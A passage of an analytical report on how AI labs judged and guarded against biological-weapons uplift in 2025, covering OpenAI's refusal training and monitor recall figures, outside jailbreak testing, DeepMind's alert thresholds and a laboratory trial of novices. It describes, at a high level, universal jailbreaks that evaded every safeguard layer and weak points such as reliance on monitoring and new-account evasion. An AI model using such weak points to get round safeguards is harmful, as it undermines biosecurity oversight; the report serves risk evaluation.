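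OpenAI published test results for the three automated parts. On hard prompts written by testers with relevant doctorates, the model gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time, leaving 12.1% unsafe. The topic classifier had a recall of 0.960, meaning that it recognised 96% of biology content. The monitor's recall for dangerous content was 0.838. Because the monitor only sees what the classifier sends on, both have to work:

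- chance that the two together catch an unsafe answer: 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80;
- chance that it gets past them: 1 − 0.80 ≈ 0.20;
- share of hard prompts that produce an unsafe answer and get it to the user: 0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%.

On a sample closer to ordinary risky traffic, the model gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time, which the same calculation reduces to about 0.6%. That is still far above Heidecke's "one in 100,000", although both sets of prompts are much harder than those in normal use.

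The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but they may not be. Wording that disguises a dangerous request from the model may also disguise it from the monitor, which would make the true figure higher than 2.4%. OpenAI tested the classifier on examples resembling everyday traffic, but tested the monitor on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier version, so the monitor might do better on ordinary dangerous requests. The system also checks a conversation at several points, which gives it more than one chance to catch a problem.

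Suppose the 2.4% figure were right and an attacker needed 20 dangerous answers (a number chosen for illustration). If each attempt were independent, the attacker would need about 840 attempts, and the monitors would block about 80 unsafe answers along the way, which should be enough to get the account banned. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because once it works, it keeps working. A low average failure rate is therefore less reassuring than evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find.

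In four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial weaknesses, none of which got past every layer of safeguards. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way, but warned that heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use was a potential single point of failure.

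### What changed with GPT-5

For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had argued that accumulated gains might already have crossed the High threshold. Three weeks later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described gpt-5-thinking as still "on the cusp" of High and said OpenAI had applied the label primarily to ensure "organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio's results support the more modest description. It found gpt-5-thinking broadly similar to o3, and both models scored well above most human experts.

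| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

OpenAI added its own test, with 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures that are not available online. The model scored highest, one percentage point above o3. OpenAI was thus giving the High label to a model that performed about as well in biology as one it had kept below High in June, so the label reflects OpenAI's growing caution more than a jump in ability.

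OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with a new method, "safe-completions", which teaches the model to be as helpful as it can without including dangerous detail. Earlier models had mostly learned either to answer a question or to refuse it. The new method suits dual-use questions where the user's intent is unclear. On the hard prompts, GPT-5 gave safe answers 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3 and 87.9% for ChatGPT Agent. On the more ordinary sample, it scored 95.7%, slightly below ChatGPT Agent's 96.9%.

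OpenAI reused the two monitors that protected ChatGPT Agent and did not test them again. With their old recall figures, the estimate for hard prompts falls from 2.4% to about 1.5%. The company also repeated its argument from the novice quiz without running a new quiz.

GPT-5 was the first High model that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface that lets other companies build the model into their own products. When a suspicious request comes through the API, OpenAI may not know whether it came from the developer or one of the developer's customers. OpenAI introduced an identifier so that developers could tell it which end user had made a request. It may withhold answers from flagged users until the monitor has checked the answers, ask developers for identity or payment details, and cut off those who try to evade the safeguards.

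Outside testing again produced mixed results. In about 380 hours, 19 specialists reported 46 possible jailbreaks in the API. OpenAI considered three of them practically useful for weapons work and said its monitor would have blocked those. FAR.AI found no attack that got high-quality answers past every layer, but UK AISI found one jailbreak that evaded them all. OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the card, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

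The decision covered GPT-5's reasoning model but not its faster standard model. OpenAI later extended the treatment to that product line. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card describes the first "Instant" model that the company treated as High in biology.

### References to the Forum

OpenAI names many outside contributors to the ChatGPT Agent decision, including SecureBio, Signature Science, FAR.AI, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For the threat model, OpenAI says it convened a wider group of experts, including some from SecureBio. It does not name the Frontier Model Forum in the ChatGPT Agent system card, the GPT-5 system card or the June warning. Anthropic, by contrast, credited a meeting that the Forum organised.

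The Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum helped fund, indirectly links the Forum's work to OpenAI's decision. But ChatGPT Agent did no better than o3 on the test's hard questions, and gpt-5-thinking scored slightly below o3 on the full test. These results could support the view that all three models were near the threshold, but they cannot explain why OpenAI changed its classification when it did.

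The Forum published its list of safeguards on 30 July, after the ChatGPT Agent launch and eight days before GPT-5, too late to be the source of OpenAI's design. OpenAI's April framework had already listed refusal training, automated monitoring, bans, jailbreak bounties, identity checks and access for trusted users as possible safeguards. OpenAI also said in the framework that it would judge thresholds on the totality of the evidence, a month before the Forum recommended much the same. Private discussions could have influenced the framework, which lists the Forum among its sources of feedback, but OpenAI does not connect any such discussion to either decision.

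OpenAI acknowledged the Forum more directly in 2026. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the Forum among the experts and public-sector partners OpenAI has worked with closely to strengthen biosecurity. The post announces a programme, launched on 29 May according to the Miami Herald, that gives vetted developers access to a biology model for defensive work. It also describes ChatGPT Agent as the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, but does not say that the Forum contributed to that decision.

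### Reception

Much of the press coverage expressed alarm. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the product would make it easier to book travel and, "just maybe, build a biological weapon". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) gave designing a virus as an example of the danger. This example was misleading because High capability concerns known threats, and OpenAI's testers had found no significant uplift in designing new ones.

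Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, responded to people who thought the risk was exaggerated. Nolan quotes him as saying that models in 2024 might have offered only what a search could find, but that this was "definitely not true today". He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He accepted that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice, but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". His argument is stronger on knowledge than on laboratory skill, which a later trial including o3 and GPT-5 tested directly.

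The warmest response came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its tests. Teran left open how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could detect and stop an attacker.

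*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, was more critical. It observed that OpenAI was, for the first time, basing its safety case on safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous ability. It argued that the weakest assumption in that case was that users would be unable to keep jailbreaking the system. OpenAI had fixed the attacks that testers found, but it was still unclear how hard the next one would be to find.

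According to the post, bans were also unlikely to work because people could open new accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against this, but in the only enforcement test it describes, staff reviewed and banned the accounts of testers active over two days. Its own framework suggests measuring how many accounts testers can create without detection, but OpenAI published no such result.

The AI Lab Watch post criticized the system card for having one "vacuous" paragraph on protecting model weights and never clearly claiming that OpenAI met the framework's High security standard. This criticism is fair, because the framework requires that standard for High models, including independent audits and strict limits on access, but OpenAI describes its controls only in broad terms. The post still rated OpenAI's overall work as similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than any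 other AI company's.

Its other main objection was that OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not already provide meaningful uplift, given that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The GPT-5 card, published about two weeks later, contained no such explanation and repeated the security paragraph almost word for word.

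## Google DeepMind's early warning and the laboratory trial of all three firms' models

Google DeepMind published its warning on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and six days before GPT-5. In Google DeepMind's tests, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which the company sets below its critical capability level (CCL). At the time, 153 novices in Massachusetts were five weeks into a laboratory trial of models from all three firms, with funding from the Forum.

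### Alerts and response plans

Google DeepMind regularly tests its most capable models, as well as any model that appears to be an exceptional jump in capability. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven weeks after the Deep Think warning, the alert should go off early enough that no model reaches the CCL unnoticed between two risk assessments. For example, if a score of 80 marked the CCL and models could gain 15 points between assessments (both numbers are invented), the alert would have to go off at 65 or below.

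After an alert, the company works out how close the model is to the CCL and writes a response plan. If the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may only add testing, but most plans centre on safeguards against misuse and theft. A model that has reached the CCL also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company reviews the safety case before release.

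An alert means only that a model may be getting close to the CCL. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no such formal step, and a model that Anthropic could not clear got the full ASL-3 protections.

### What Google DeepMind found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that Deep Think knows enough about parts of some CBRN attack scenarios to reach the early alert threshold, and that further study is needed to determine whether it has also reached the critical capability level (CCL). In the safeguards section, the company goes slightly further, writing that it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think has reached the CCL. Anthropic had said something similar about Claude Opus 4, and both companies added safeguards without waiting to settle the question.

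The alert was based mainly on expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios as an attacker with few resources. Google DeepMind then asked them how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's chances and how much time it would save. Their estimates of an attacker's chances without the model varied, but they thought Deep Think would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

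Other tests gave similar results, with some caveats. Deep Think beat the next best Gemini model on all the multiple-choice benchmarks in the card, including an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Outside testers found some of its advice specific and usable, but the model also made occasional mistakes that only an expert would notice. These mistakes matter a great deal because the threshold concerns unskilled attackers, who would miss them.

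The CCL has no baseline year, but a footnote in the card defines the baseline as no use of generative AI. That baseline works much like the fixed years in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds.

Google DeepMind withheld its threat models to prevent misuse. It also didn't publish the experts' numerical estimates or the alert threshold, so readers can't tell whether Deep Think had only just reached that threshold.

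### The safeguards on Deep Think

The company released Deep Think with training and system-level blocks against dangerous answers, and limited how much each person could use it. Automated systems review conversations afterwards and flag possible misuse for human reviewers, including CBRN specialists. The company can then disable the account. Red teams try both universal jailbreaks and ones that work only on particular questions. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, the company assumes an attacker would need sustained help.

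Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed a safety case for Deep Think before launch. The framework required this only for models at a CCL, so the company treated Deep Think much as if it had reached one.

Google DeepMind did not add security for the model's weights in response to the alert. It said its protections already matched the second of the security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is all its framework required at this CCL. The card has no figures on how often attackers got past the CBRN safeguards. Outsiders therefore have less evidence of how well those safeguards work than they have for OpenAI, which published failure rates for its monitors, or Anthropic, which ran a public jailbreaking challenge.

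### From an alert to "not reached"

Version 3.0 of the framework, dated 22 September 2025, changed the CBRN threshold. The old CCL concerned a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. A model meets the new one if it gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", judged against a set of reference scenarios. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. In a hypothetical case, a model that raised the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2% would add 10 expected deaths. A model with extensive biological knowledge may still add little expected harm if attackers would fail at some other step. In a blog post about the change, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling.

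Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the CCL. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold under the revised framework. Experts found that it mostly saved time and that its answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. The company kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution.

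Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory benchmarks and about as well as earlier models on the virology test, yet only Deep Think triggered the alert. Google DeepMind changed its threshold between the two assessments. It describes the revised framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, and that may well be true. However, the company did not publish the analysis that cleared Deep Think, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from better evidence and how much from a higher threshold.

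Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), of 17 April 2026, partly filled the gap below the new CCL by introducing a "tracked capability level" for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". These models need safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but no safety case. The company also raised its recommended security for the CCL to a level it calls 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, this was the only version to appear without a press release, though the company added a note to its September blog post.

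Version 3.1 also lets the company respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. This is reasonable when an alert comes too early, but outsiders can't compare one alert with the next unless they know when the threshold has moved.

In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said the company's models had still not reached the threshold. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* quotes her as saying the company would not launch a model at a CCL without appropriate mitigations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses CBRN risk separately against the CCL and the new tracked level.

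### The Forum and the public reaction

Google DeepMind does not mention the Forum in the Deep Think card. In version 3.0 of its framework, it writes that the wider conversation about safety frameworks informed its own, and a footnote links to material from the UK government, the evaluation group METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Forum. The Forum link leads to its technical reports, whereas its paper on biosafety thresholds is an issue brief. This general acknowledgement is not evidence that the Forum influenced the August alert.

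The alert seems to have attracted less comment than Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions, perhaps because it appeared deep in a model card. Most of the relevant criticism came earlier and concerned how much Google disclosed. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to governments. A spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were coming. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the detail of Google DeepMind's chemical and biological test reporting "moderate" and Anthropic's "high". The Deep Think model card does more to address the complaint about missing documentation than the one about detail.

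### A trial in a real laboratory

The three firms had relied mostly on benchmarks, expert opinion and written work, such as Anthropic's planning trial and OpenAI's novice quiz. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models helped people with hands-on work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

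The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start and GPT-5 from its release on 7 August. The models ran without safety classifiers.

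Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The five tasks used harmless materials to simulate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for the work. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, sat on the advisory board, which gave input on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out. Staff from all three AI firms helped with design and operations.

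| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| "Typical" task, from a pooled model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result was that the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core tasks. The strongest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the difference just missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) and reached it among those who attended regularly (p = 0.025). The second result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons.

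The pooled estimate, which combines all five tasks, gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task of this kind, but the team devised the analysis after seeing the results. People with models also got further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people completed the step with models than without them.

### Why the trial can't exclude a doubling

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so a few individuals could have reversed the result. If two more people with models and two fewer without them had finished, the ratio of completion rates would have been about 2.0 ((6/77) ÷ (3/76)) instead of 0.79.

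Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If models really doubled the success rate, from 4% to 8%, a trial of this size would produce on average about three completions without models and six with them. But in roughly one trial in ten, the group with models would still have fewer completions. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is close to a doubling when success is this rare.

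The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The internet group succeeded at about half the rate they predicted, and the group with models at about a fifth. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with a model's help, but they may have been right that models roughly double the odds, because both intervals in the table extend to 2.62.

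As evidence about the 2025 thresholds, the trial makes a very large effect on novices' laboratory work unlikely, but a moderate effect is still possible. It provides little evidence about a complete attack. Participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made their task harder. But they also had at most 156 hours each and could not study at home, whereas Anthropic's threshold allows for someone with up to a year.

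The trial's results came too late for that summer's decisions, but in November Google DeepMind used preliminary results as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL. It describes the trial as "co-funded and coordinated" by the Forum, and acknowledged that the participants had used an earlier Gemini model. This is a documented case of a member using Forum-backed work in its risk assessment, although the work supported a finding that the model did not reach the threshold.

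### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One explanation for the weak results is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing and watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

However, the models' own mistakes were at least part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look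 like the main obstacle.

But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had a combination that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded at the hands-on part, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The people who chose correctly may have been more able, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, the revision is substantial and weakens the case that novices will fail for lack of tacit knowledge however good the models become.

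Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written prompts better. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. Hong and colleagues had warned against treating their results as a worst case. I would be wary of using the trial as reassurance about the models of late 2026.

### Novices or experts

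People with technical training may be a greater concern than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can get more out of a model because they ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. According to Google DeepMind, outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro also found that it could save time for people with technical training, but was of little use to those with less training and sometimes hindered them. OpenAI's experts had expected ChatGPT Agent to be most useful to people with laboratory experience. A trained person also starts much closer to being able to cause harm, so a small improvement could matter more.

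The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts, so a model that made even a small fraction of them capable would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote their 2025 thresholds around people with only basic training, so the trial tested roughly the right group for those decisions. But a null result for novices does not rule out considerable uplift for graduate students with relevant laboratory experience, whom the trial excluded.
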